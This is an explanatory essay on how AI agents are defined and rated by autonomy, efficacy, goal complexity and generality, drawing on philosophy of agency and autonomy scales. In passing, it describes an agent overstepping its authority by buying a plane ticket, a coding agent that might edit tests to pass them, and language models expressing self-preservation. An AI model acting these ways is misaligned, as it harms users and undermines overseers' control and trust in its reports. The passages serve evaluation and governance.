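# Characterising AI agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

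## What is an AI agent, and why is a yes-or-no definition not enough?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals by acting on an environment, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Examples include programs that book travel, repair faulty software, drive taxis or play the board game Go. Computer scientists have built such systems for decades, but a new wave of interest began in 2023, when developers started to build agents around large language models, the neural networks trained on text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

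AI agents differ in what they can do as well as in how well they do it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a superhuman level but can do nothing outside the game. A chatbot can discuss almost any subject, yet it cannot send an email unless someone connects it to a mail account. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind proposed a way to record such differences. They rate each agent separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, instead of setting a rule for what counts as an agent.

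### One agent at work

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant for help baking a chocolate cake that night. A plain chatbot would reply with a recipe, while an agent would work out the ingredients, find shops that sell them and have everything delivered.

The trained neural network at the core of such an agent, the model, only produces output such as text. Software around it, the scaffold, connects that output to the world. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the scaffold feeds prompts to the model and converts its replies into forms that outside systems can use. For the cake, the scaffold might start by sending the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the model may call, such as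 a web search and a shop's ordering system. The model writes a short plan and then a request, in a fixed format, to search for shops that deliver before evening. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model receives next. The nearest shop turns out to have no cocoa, so the model revises the plan and requests another search. After a few more rounds, it requests an order.

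Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents as just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The environment is whatever the agent can observe and alter, which in the cake example means the shops' websites and, through them, what is delivered. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for engineering teams, lists common ways for the loop to end, including an error, a limit on the number of turns, or a model reply with no further tool request. It also distinguishes data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which send a message or change a record. Searching for a cake uses a data tool, and ordering it uses an action tool.

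The user is the agent's principal, meaning the person, group or other system that the agent acts for and that may direct it. Other people also affect what the agent does. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the company that built the scaffold could have required approval before any purchase, and the user could have withheld the authority to spend. Because the same model can cause losses in one system and be harmless in another, "agent" refers to the whole system and "model" only to its core.

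### Four definitions and a thermostat

The broadest of the well-known definitions comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines an agent as anything that an observer can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts that carry out its actions. Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent, even one that prints payslips. Russell and Norvig may not have seen this as a problem, since they meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

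Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wanted to tell agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again, and the payslips it prints do not normally change what it reads next. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, though one that watches a writer type and corrects on the fly might well qualify. Agency also depends on the environment, so a robot whose only sensor is a camera stops being an agent in the dark. A thermostat does meet the definition, because it continuously senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this as one of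 the risks of offering a definition, and they conceded that the resulting class was too large to be useful without further requirements.

Michael Wooldridge's 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defined an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment, without intervention from humans or other systems, to meet its design objectives. This definition, too, includes a thermostat, as well as xbiff, a small Unix program that watches a mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives. Wooldridge therefore defined a narrower class, the intelligent agent, which must respond promptly to changes, take the initiative in pursuing its goals, and interact with other agents or people. He noted that researchers agreed on little beyond autonomy, partly because they were building agents for different purposes. Learning from experience, for example, is essential in some applications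 and undesirable in others.

By 2023 the concern had moved from classifying software to governing it. Shavit and colleagues characterise agentic AI systems by their ability to take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. They do not discuss thermostats, but the last condition excludes a thermostat, because its designer specified all of its behaviour in two rules.

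| Definition | What it requires beyond sensing and acting | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Nothing | Agent | Agent, if input counts as sensing |
| Franklin and Graesser | An agenda, action over time, effects on later sensing | Agent | Not an agent |
| Wooldridge | Autonomous action toward design objectives | Agent | Not an agent |
| Shavit and colleagues | Sustained progress toward goals, behaviour not specified in advance | Not an agent | Not an agent |

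All four definitions describe a system that acts on its surroundings, and three of them include a goal that it acts to achieve. They differ in how much else they require. Shavit and colleagues contrasted agentic systems with models that only answer questions, but they found no clear line between agents and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree.

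### What people call an agent in 2026

Vendors apply the word "agent" to many products that the narrower definitions exclude. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, gathered 102 products marketed as AI agents and recorded what companies advertised each one as doing. Of these, 98 retrieved information and 44 made recommendations; the list includes Netflix's recommendation system and Spotify's AI DJ. Only 36 automated a process, and 18 operated an interface or issued commands directly, so at least 48 did neither. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) puts systems that only aid human decisions at the low end of agency, and OpenAI does not count simple chatbots or models that answer in a single turn as agents. Because the count relies on marketing copy and excludes products for specialists, such as the programming tool Cursor, it is better evidence of how firms use the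 word than of what agents in general can do.

*Defining AI Agents*, a September survey by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent of Duke University (2026), still finds no standard definition. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, came to the same view in July. The survey compares definitions from two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents by what the user gets, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which concerns who chooses the steps.

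Suppose a system for paying invoices uses a language model to read each invoice, then checks and pays it by a sequence that a programmer fixed in code. It meets OpenAI's one-line definition of an agent, because it accomplishes a task on someone's behalf with nobody watching. Anthropic would call it a workflow, because the code, not the model, determines the steps. The two companies' definitions are closer than this suggests, since OpenAI also requires, later in the same guide, that the model control the workflow. Even so, the first example agent in the guide has only one tool, which fetches the weather. OpenAI's wording also varies between documents. Its developer page *Agents* keeps the phrase about tasks "on your behalf", whereas *A business leader's guide to working with agents* requires a system that can plan, decide and act independently within guardrails that humans set.

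The adjective "agentic" adds to the confusion. Anthropic uses "agentic systems" to cover both workflows and agents. Shavit and colleagues use "agentic" for systems with a high degree of agenticness, which they sometimes simply call agents. Inria quotes academic researchers who contrast agentic AI with AI agents and say it involves several agents working together. Lassiter and Bent see a practical problem in this confusion. A system that calls a tool, a system that pursues a long objective by itself and a system that adapts over time need different tests, but researchers may publish results on all of them under one name, so readers cannot compare or reproduce the findings.

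Users misjudge agents as well. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who had never used an agent attempt everyday jobs, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with OpenAI's Operator and a rival product called Manus. Most participants managed reasonably well and rated the agents as good or better, but they were much less sure what an agent would do with a request. Some hesitated to type anything in case the agent did too much, which Shome and colleagues called "prompt gambling". When Operator asked people to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were being told to make the slides themselves, and one participant complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

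Lassiter and Bent attribute these episodes to loose definitions. The study does not show this, because it had no comparison group given a clearer definition, and a confusing interface could explain much of what happened. A better definition might not have helped anyway, since a person could know exactly what makes something an agent and still not know whether Operator can make slides without a Google account.

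### The adviser and the trader

For a regulator or a safety tester, the same lack of detail has larger consequences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute market transactions worth millions of dollars by itself. Both could run on the same model and read the same market data, differing only in a tool for placing orders. If the model misplaced a decimal point, a client could question the first system's strange suggestion, but the second system would place the order and lose money.

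A regulator who must first decide whether each system is an agent has no good option. Under a definition as broad as Russell and Norvig's, the adviser and the trader are both agents with the same duties, so the regulator either burdens the adviser with controls meant for the trader or lets the trader operate under rules meant for the adviser. Under a definition that requires action in the world, only the trader is an agent, and the rules don't cover the adviser even if thousands of clients copy its recommendations without reading them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn of both unnecessary barriers and dangerous gaps in oversight. A yes-or-no label also doesn't distinguish one trader from another. A system that may spend a hundred dollars and must wait for a person to approve each order is classified the same way as a system with free use of an entire fund.

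Testers need to know which tests to run. For the adviser, they would check the quality of its recommendations. For the trader, they would also check whether it respects spending limits, whether it repeats an order after a network error and whether it stops on command. The tests needed can change suddenly even if the model stays the same, because a company that connects the adviser to a brokerage account turns it into a trader.

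A law either applies to a system or does not, so it needs a cutoff. That cutoff can be based on the property that creates the hazard, such as the power to place orders above a certain sum, without defining "agent", although a single definition would be easy to administer. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of specialists in AI, law and policy, likewise advise against a single dividing line between agents and other systems. They recommend looking at a cluster of properties that systems can have to different degrees.

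### Four dimensions from seven definitions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel took that approach in an April 2025 preprint, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. They began with seven influential definitions from computer science (the four in the table above and three more from 2023 and 2024). They looked for recurring elements, matched phrases from the definitions to each element, and gave each element a scale from 0 to 5. Unlike some philosophical accounts of agency, theirs does not require an agent to have humanlike beliefs or desires.

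Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without direction or oversight from its principal. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to human life and well-being. Goal complexity is the intricacy of the goals the agent can pursue, including goals that it must break into subgoals or trade off against one another. Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which the agent works well.

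The seven definitions support these four dimensions unevenly. Most mention autonomy or goals directly, but Russell and Norvig's mentions neither, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have to infer both from its phrase about acting through effectors. They admit that generality is not explicit in every definition, and they rely on the separate debate about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, to support including it. Shavit and colleagues, whose definition is one of the seven, explicitly distinguish the generality of a system's capabilities from its agenticness. The case for the four dimensions therefore depends less on support from earlier definitions than on whether the dimensions separate systems that need different treatment.

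Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an AI agent on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They call the four ratings its agentic profile and keep them separate instead of adding them into one score. An adviser that recommends trades and a trader that places orders, built on the same model for the same market, would have much the same goal complexity and generality. They would differ in efficacy, and also in autonomy if the trader needs nobody's approval for its orders.

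## In what sense can agency come in degrees?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings run from 0 to 5, which makes sense only if a system can have more or less of what makes something an agent. Theories of agency differ on whether this is possible. In some, a being either meets the threshold for agency or doesn't. In others, agency increases gradually from thermostats to humans. According to one view from biology, software has no agency to rate.

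### Acting for a reason

Most analytic philosophers since the 1960s have understood agency as the capacity to act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* calls this the standard conception and credits it to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this view, something a person does is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has acted, because they turned on the light intentionally.

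Davidson's work also led to what philosophers call the standard theory, which explains intentional action by its causes. For example, a person goes to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some there. Davidson called this pair of desire and belief a "primary reason", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains. The pair has to cause the action in the right way. If a waiter wants to drop a tray on a rude customer, and the thought makes him tremble so badly that the tray slips, he has not dropped it intentionally.

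This looks like a threshold, since a being either has states that cause its behaviour in this way or lacks them. Davidson set the threshold high, holding that only humans have the relevant attitudes because having them requires competence in a language. Language models have made that requirement less useful for telling people from machines, but Davidson treated language as necessary for belief, not as proof of it.

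The theory still leaves some room for degrees. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons, unlike other agents, also have desires about their own desires, and Michael Bratman added long-term policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Both describe richer kinds of agency above the threshold. The threshold may also not be entirely sharp, because most defenders of the theory require an agent to have internal states that represent the world and that it can combine in reasoning, and a system might combine them more or less freely.

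To grade an AI agent this way, however, a rater would have to identify which states inside a neural network are beliefs, and behaviour alone may not reveal that. There is also no finished analysis of agency to turn into a scale. Davidson wrote in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) that his own essay on the subject left "the central request for an analysis of agency" unanswered.

### Predicting from goals

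Daniel Dennett asked how best to predict a system rather than searching for its inner states. To predict a chess program, one could track the currents in its circuits (the physical stance) or work from what its programmers designed it to do (the design stance). One could also assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so expect it to take an undefended queen (the intentional stance). He thought it appropriate to treat something as an agent when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour.

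Agency then comes in degrees, because the advantage of predicting from goals can be large or small. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through three of Dennett's cases. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is on the borderline, since "if the room is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well.

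A high score under the intentional stance does not imply much power or independence. AlphaGo's network would score very well, though it can only propose moves, and only once someone starts a game. The score is closest to a measure of goal-directedness, the extent to which pursuit of a goal explains behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings depend on other things as well.

The score also depends on who is predicting. An observer with complete knowledge of AlphaGo's circuits and unlimited time could predict its moves without attributing goals to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recounts a long dispute over whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or only behave as if they were. It treats an account of as-if agency as valuable whichever side is right.

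### A thermostat and a maze-solver

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of explanation. A "device" explanation is a rule that says which output follows which input. An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. Let D be the probability that the device explanations, averaged by their initial plausibility, gave to the behaviour that the observer saw, and let G be the same figure for the agent explanations. If both families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

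P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

For example, a simplified thermostat might sense only "cold" or "warm" and turn the heating on or off, so there are four possible rules. Suppose there are also four possible goals: to stay at the set temperature, to get as hot as possible, to get as cold as possible, or to stay as far from the set temperature as possible. Each goal would lead to the same behaviour as one of the rules. The observer sees heating when the room is cold and none when it is warm, which fits one rule in four and one goal in four. G and D are both 1/4, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is exactly 50%. Watching for longer would not change this, because the matching rule and goal always lead to the same behaviour.

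Suppose a program solves a maze with four exits. It passes ten forks, each painted a different colour, and at each one it takes the turn on the shortest route to the north exit. A device rule must list a turn for each colour, and only one of the 1,024 possible lists fits, so D is 1/1,024. Only one of the four exits fits as a goal, so G is 1/4. The probability that the program is an agent is therefore 256/257, or about 99.6%.

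The experiments in *Agents and Devices* applied the same idea on a larger scale. The researchers steered a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons, then compared those four goals, as explanations of its movement, with rules that responded to the square ahead and the previous move. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was strongly favoured. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to 1. They rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that was 36 steps away. The less direct route produced higher odds because it was longer and harder to explain by a simple rule. The probability therefore measures how sure an observer should be that a goal explains the behaviour, not the amount of agency.

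In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead test whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues criticise Orseau's method because a test based only on past behaviour can mistake such a lucky fit for the pursuit of a goal. They add that the method has nothing to compress when a system has very few possible behaviours, as with the thermostat above.

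"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right on ice. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The experimenter can also make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese.

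If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have reversed the rule if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

One program might solve the maze by planning from a map, and another by following a list of turns it learned in training. If the steering is then reversed, so that a command to go left turns the program right, the planner sends the opposite commands once it is told of the change, while the list-follower gets lost.

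| System | Orseau and colleagues: probability of an agent | Kenton and colleagues: agent by itself? | Agent together with its design or training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 50% | No | Yes |
| Maze-solver with a learned list | 99.6% | No | Yes |
| Maze-solver with a map | 99.6% | Yes | Yes |

The two maze-solvers took the same route, so Orseau's test cannot distinguish them. The difference matters for safety because only the planner would keep heading for its goal after someone changed its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies learned by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, resemble the list-follower because they stay fixed after training. A coding agent built on a fixed language model could still adapt as the planner does. If it read a notice that a command now deleted files instead of copying them, it might choose another command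 without being retrained.

Kenton's test gives a yes or no for each decision, but systems can differ in how many changes they adapt to and how quickly. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses such differences to describe agency along eight dimensions, including degrees of freedom, influence, and the speed and effectiveness of adaptation.

### Choosing a frame of reference

The thermostat has counted as an agent, a borderline case or a non-agent, depending on the test. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such variation is unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency, largely from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, and argue that applying any of them requires the observer to make a choice that facts about the system do not determine.

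1. An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can treat either as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With an AI agent, an observer might draw the line around the model alone or around the model and its scaffold.
2. An agent is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls to a wrecking ball does not knock itself down. Kenton's method can locate such sources in a causal model, but the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reports that their algorithm finds an agent in one version of the mouse example and none in another, although the two are essentially the same causal model.
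3. An agent has a goal. Any behaviour fits some goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.
4. An agent adapts. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, so in one sense it adapts. Its rule never changes, so in another sense it does not.

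Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame. Because agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that a system has or lacks agency only relative to a frame.

The maze shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose the route to the north exit goes left at all ten forks. An observer who can tell the colours apart still has 1,024 lists to consider, and puts the probability of an agent at 99.6%. To a colour-blind observer the forks look alike, so the only rules are "always left" and "always right". D rises to 1/2, and the probability of an agent falls to about 33%. Orseau and colleagues' results include a similar reversal. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The model classed it as an agent if goals were allowed to change along the way, and as a device if not.

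The argument shows that a verdict requires such choices, but Abel and colleagues' further claim that the choices are arbitrary is harder to accept. They neither formally define a frame nor give a proof, and they leave open whether some principle, such as predictive power, could select the best frame. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also casts doubt on whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, because there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent. By contrast, Dung holds in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that simple goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour, which the intentional stance only helps people to see.

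Even if agency is relative to a frame, as Abel and colleagues argue, AI agents can still be rated on a scale. Speed is also relative to a frame, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed against the road. Raters of AI agents would have to agree on where the system ends, whether its training counts as part of it and which goals to consider. They could compare only ratings made in the same frame.

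A coding agent whose changes an engineer must approve has limited autonomy if the engineer is counted as separate from it, but the agent and engineer together may need nobody's permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition counts the engineer as separate, because it measures autonomy by how far an agent can act without direction from a principal, which places the principal outside the agent. The definition does not settle whether an agent that starts a dozen copies of itself is one agent or thirteen.

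### Several dimensions instead of one

If different tests pick out different properties, one response is to stop looking for a single quantity. Leonard Dung, a philosopher, describes agency by five dimensions, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- **Goal-directedness** begins with reliably seeking some states and avoiding others. At a higher level, a system works out the value of possible outcomes and chooses its actions accordingly.
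- **Autonomy** is the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at a higher level, to rely on what one has learned more than on what a designer built in.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning** is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- **Intentionality** is the ability to act for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

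In this scheme, the standard theory covers intentionality and Dennett's account covers goal-directedness, so accounts that looked like rivals describe different properties. The scheme also distinguishes the two maze-solvers. The list-follower has only learned which turns to take, which Dung calls habitual control, while the planner has the more demanding form of goal-directedness. Psychologists test for the same difference in animals by making a food less attractive and seeing whether a trained rat still works for it.

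Dung prefers several dimensions because a single score would hide differences that people want to explain. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have very little efficacy in Dung's sense but are full agents in every other respect. On a single score, they would have to count either as barely agents or as no different from anyone else.

A can still have more agency than B on this account, provided that A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The map-using maze-solver has more agency than the list-follower in this sense. Often, though, each system scores higher on something, so neither has more agency overall, as with a planner inside a simulation and a factory robot that works by habit. If scores on the five dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one of two systems would score higher on all five in only one of 16 comparisons,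 or one in eight with four dimensions. Real scores are probably related, which would make clear rankings more common, but ranking all agents would require deciding how much each dimension counts.

Dung defends the scheme as useful and leaves open whether it also captures what agency is. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, likewise suggests thinking of agency in several dimensions instead of seeking one canonical definition. Which dimensions are useful depends on the purpose. Dung wants to compare animals, people and machines and to clarify questions about their moral status, so reflection on one's own reasons belongs on the list, but a regulator may have little use for that dimension.

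### Does software have any agency to grade?

All the accounts so far allow software to be an agent in principle, although Davidson's own requirements might exclude it in practice. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) and Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024) defended the stricter view, drawn from biology, that only a self-maintaining organism can be an agent.

A bacterium dies if it fails to swim away from poison, and it builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Its boundary and its standard of success therefore come from how it keeps itself alive, not from an observer. A thermostat's set temperature matters only to the people in the room, and the thermostat is no worse off if the room gets too cold. Likewise, an AI agent loses nothing if it books the wrong flight. On this view, such a system has no agency whether it is rated 2 or 4, and the rating measures how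 well it serves other people's purposes.

This is also a good answer to Abel and colleagues. They can reply that an animal's boundary is sometimes unclear, as with the person and the stick. But that does not make every boundary equally good. However, taking organisms as the model does not by itself exclude machines. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) treats living things as the primary examples of agents, yet its working definition allows any agent to have any goal.

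In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, though they don't rule it out for all software. One of their reasons is that current systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This fits a thermostat better than an agent that receives a new goal from each user in ordinary language and finds steps that nobody programmed, though the biologist can still say that the goal belongs to the user.

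Dung replies that a useful account should not exclude artificial agents in advance. If it did, a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human would not be an agent, which Dung finds implausible, and the account could not be used to describe how AI systems differ. This is a reason to adopt a broad concept, but it does not refute the biological one. Dung accepts that research might show that agency needs a biological basis.

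Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reply more modestly that a robot can cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without having humanlike beliefs about the room, so their ratings do not depend on such beliefs. This answers the standard theory better than it answers the biologists, who object that the robot has no stake in what it does. The biologists attribute agency to bacteria, so they do not require humanlike beliefs either.

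That complaint often makes no difference to governance. The trading agent that misplaces a decimal point loses the same amount of money whether or not it has anything at stake. Its autonomy and efficacy ratings depend on whether someone must approve its orders and how much those orders can affect, not on its inner life or survival.

Goal complexity is harder to rate in purely functional terms, because the rater has to say what the goal is. A coding agent asked to repair a program until it passes a set of tests might be aiming for a working program or merely for a passing result. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the tests are sound, but to different behaviour when the agent finds that it can edit the tests. A record of past successes fits both goals, so to discover which one the agent has, a tester must change what its actions achieve, as Kenton and colleagues recommend.

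The biologists' point about survival can also become a practical test. *Agency from a causal perspective* observes that content recommenders and satellite navigation systems pursue goals to some extent but show no drive to preserve themselves, whereas language models express a desire for self-preservation. What a model writes about itself is weak evidence of what it would do, but testers can check directly whether an agent resists being switched off. The result matters for safety even if the agent is not alive.

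A functional rating is not enough to decide questions of blame or moral status. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a Canadian symposium, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. Dung likewise says that minimal goal-directedness does not show that a being's interests matter to it in a morally relevant sense. A regulator can learn from a high autonomy rating that nobody was supervising the trading agent when it lost the money, but the rating doesn't make the agent responsible for the loss instead of the firm that deployed it.

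## How is an agent's autonomy graded, and who sets it?

Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before anyone built agents from language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten ways to divide control of an underwater robot between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer performs the whole task without help or direction. A laboratory system at MIT from the same period fell between these extremes. An operator could press one button to make a mechanical arm unscrew a nut and drop it in a box. Control then returned to the operator, who could also take over sooner by pulling a control stick or pressing a stop button.

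By the end of the 1990s, researchers also saw the middle levels as a way to keep operators involved. People who only watch a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes partial automation as a possible remedy.

The best-known autonomy scale today is for cars. SAE International, an engineers' association, first issued it in 2014 and revised it in 2021. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. The car assists with one function at Level 1 and with several at Level 2, while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over while those conditions hold, and at Level 5 the car can drive itself under any conditions.

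These levels depend on the role that the car's design assigns to the driver, not on what the driver actually does. Under the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, and a Level 2 car remains Level 2 even if its driver falls asleep.

### Six levels for AI agents

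Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving scale to AI agents of every kind:

| Level | What the agent does by itself | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: no autonomy | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1: restricted | A single automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2: partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: intermediate | Most tasks | Provides input for critical decisions |
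| A.4: high | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold |
| A.5: full | All tasks | Nothing |

Each level combines a share of tasks with a degree of oversight. Both change steadily down the table, but a real system can match one level on tasks and another on oversight. A coding agent might be able to write, test and publish a program by itself, which fits A.5, but if its owner has set it to ask before every command, its supervision is closer to A.1 or A.2. A program that sorts invoices all night with nobody watching performs a single task, as in A.1, with the supervision of A.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no rule for choosing a level when the two columns point to different ones.

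Autonomy is easier to grade on the driving scale because driving is one well-understood task. An AI agent has no fixed list of tasks, so a rater has to decide what "most tasks" refers to. An agent that issues refunds without help could rate A.4 if the list covers only refunds, and A.1 if it covers everything a customer service department does.

The mixture also complicates the advice Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw from their scale. They want oversight to increase with autonomy. An A.1 agent might need only periodic review, whereas an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. But they also hold that an agent can reach a higher level only if its principal directs or oversees it less. Taken literally, this means that a firm that responded to an A.5 rating by adding supervision would lower the rating.

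One solution is to define the autonomy level by what the agent could do without direction, and to treat oversight as a safeguard that people add afterwards. Another is to distinguish needing permission from being monitored. For example, a trading agent may place orders without asking anyone while a person watches the account and can freeze it.

### One request at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy only by how much the user supervises the agent. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without involvement from its user, who may be a person or another AI agent. It names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

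To show that the level of autonomy is a separate choice, they keep everything else the same. Their example agent runs on a model that can operate a computer through its screen. It can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the computer with its user. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | How the user can intervene |
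|---|---|---|
| L1: operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. | The user controls everything, and the agent carries out no suggestion without approval. |
| L2: collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent then reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. | The user can edit the agent's work or take over any part of it. |
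| L3: consultant | The agent does the research, asking which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take over. |
| L4: approver | The agent does the research and chooses the data. It asks for passwords and for approval of the report's format. | The user can approve, refuse or supply what is missing. |
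| L5: observer | The agent produces the whole report, including the code and charts. | The user can read a log and switch the agent off. |

The agents also respond differently to obstacles. When the L2 agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get access or skip the article. The L4 agent asks for a password and skips any articles it still cannot open. An L5 agent keeps trying solutions or changes its approach without asking anyone.

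Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment, so even an agent whose only tool is a calculator could run unsupervised all day. They recommend L1 for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences or someone must answer for the result. L4 suits work with many small decisions, though its users may start approving requests without reading them.

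The example shows that an agent's ability does not determine its autonomy level. Ability still affects which levels are sensible, since a model that invents references can run at L5 but will give its user a report with invented references in it.

An agent's ability also affects its level in the test that Feng and colleagues propose, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a standby user offers approvals in the next round, then advice, then more active help in later rounds. The agent's level is the one at which it first passes.

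If the threshold is 80%, an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice rates L3. If the developer installs a better model that succeeds on 85% of tasks alone, the rating rises to L5, even if the product still stops to ask its user the same questions. The test measures the least supervision an agent needs to reach the threshold, which may differ from the amount its design provides.

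### The hardest task an agent can finish

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, treat autonomy entirely as an ability. In this March study, an agent's autonomy is the most complex kind of task that it completes by itself at or above a set success rate. If SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is the required rate, then:

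Autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

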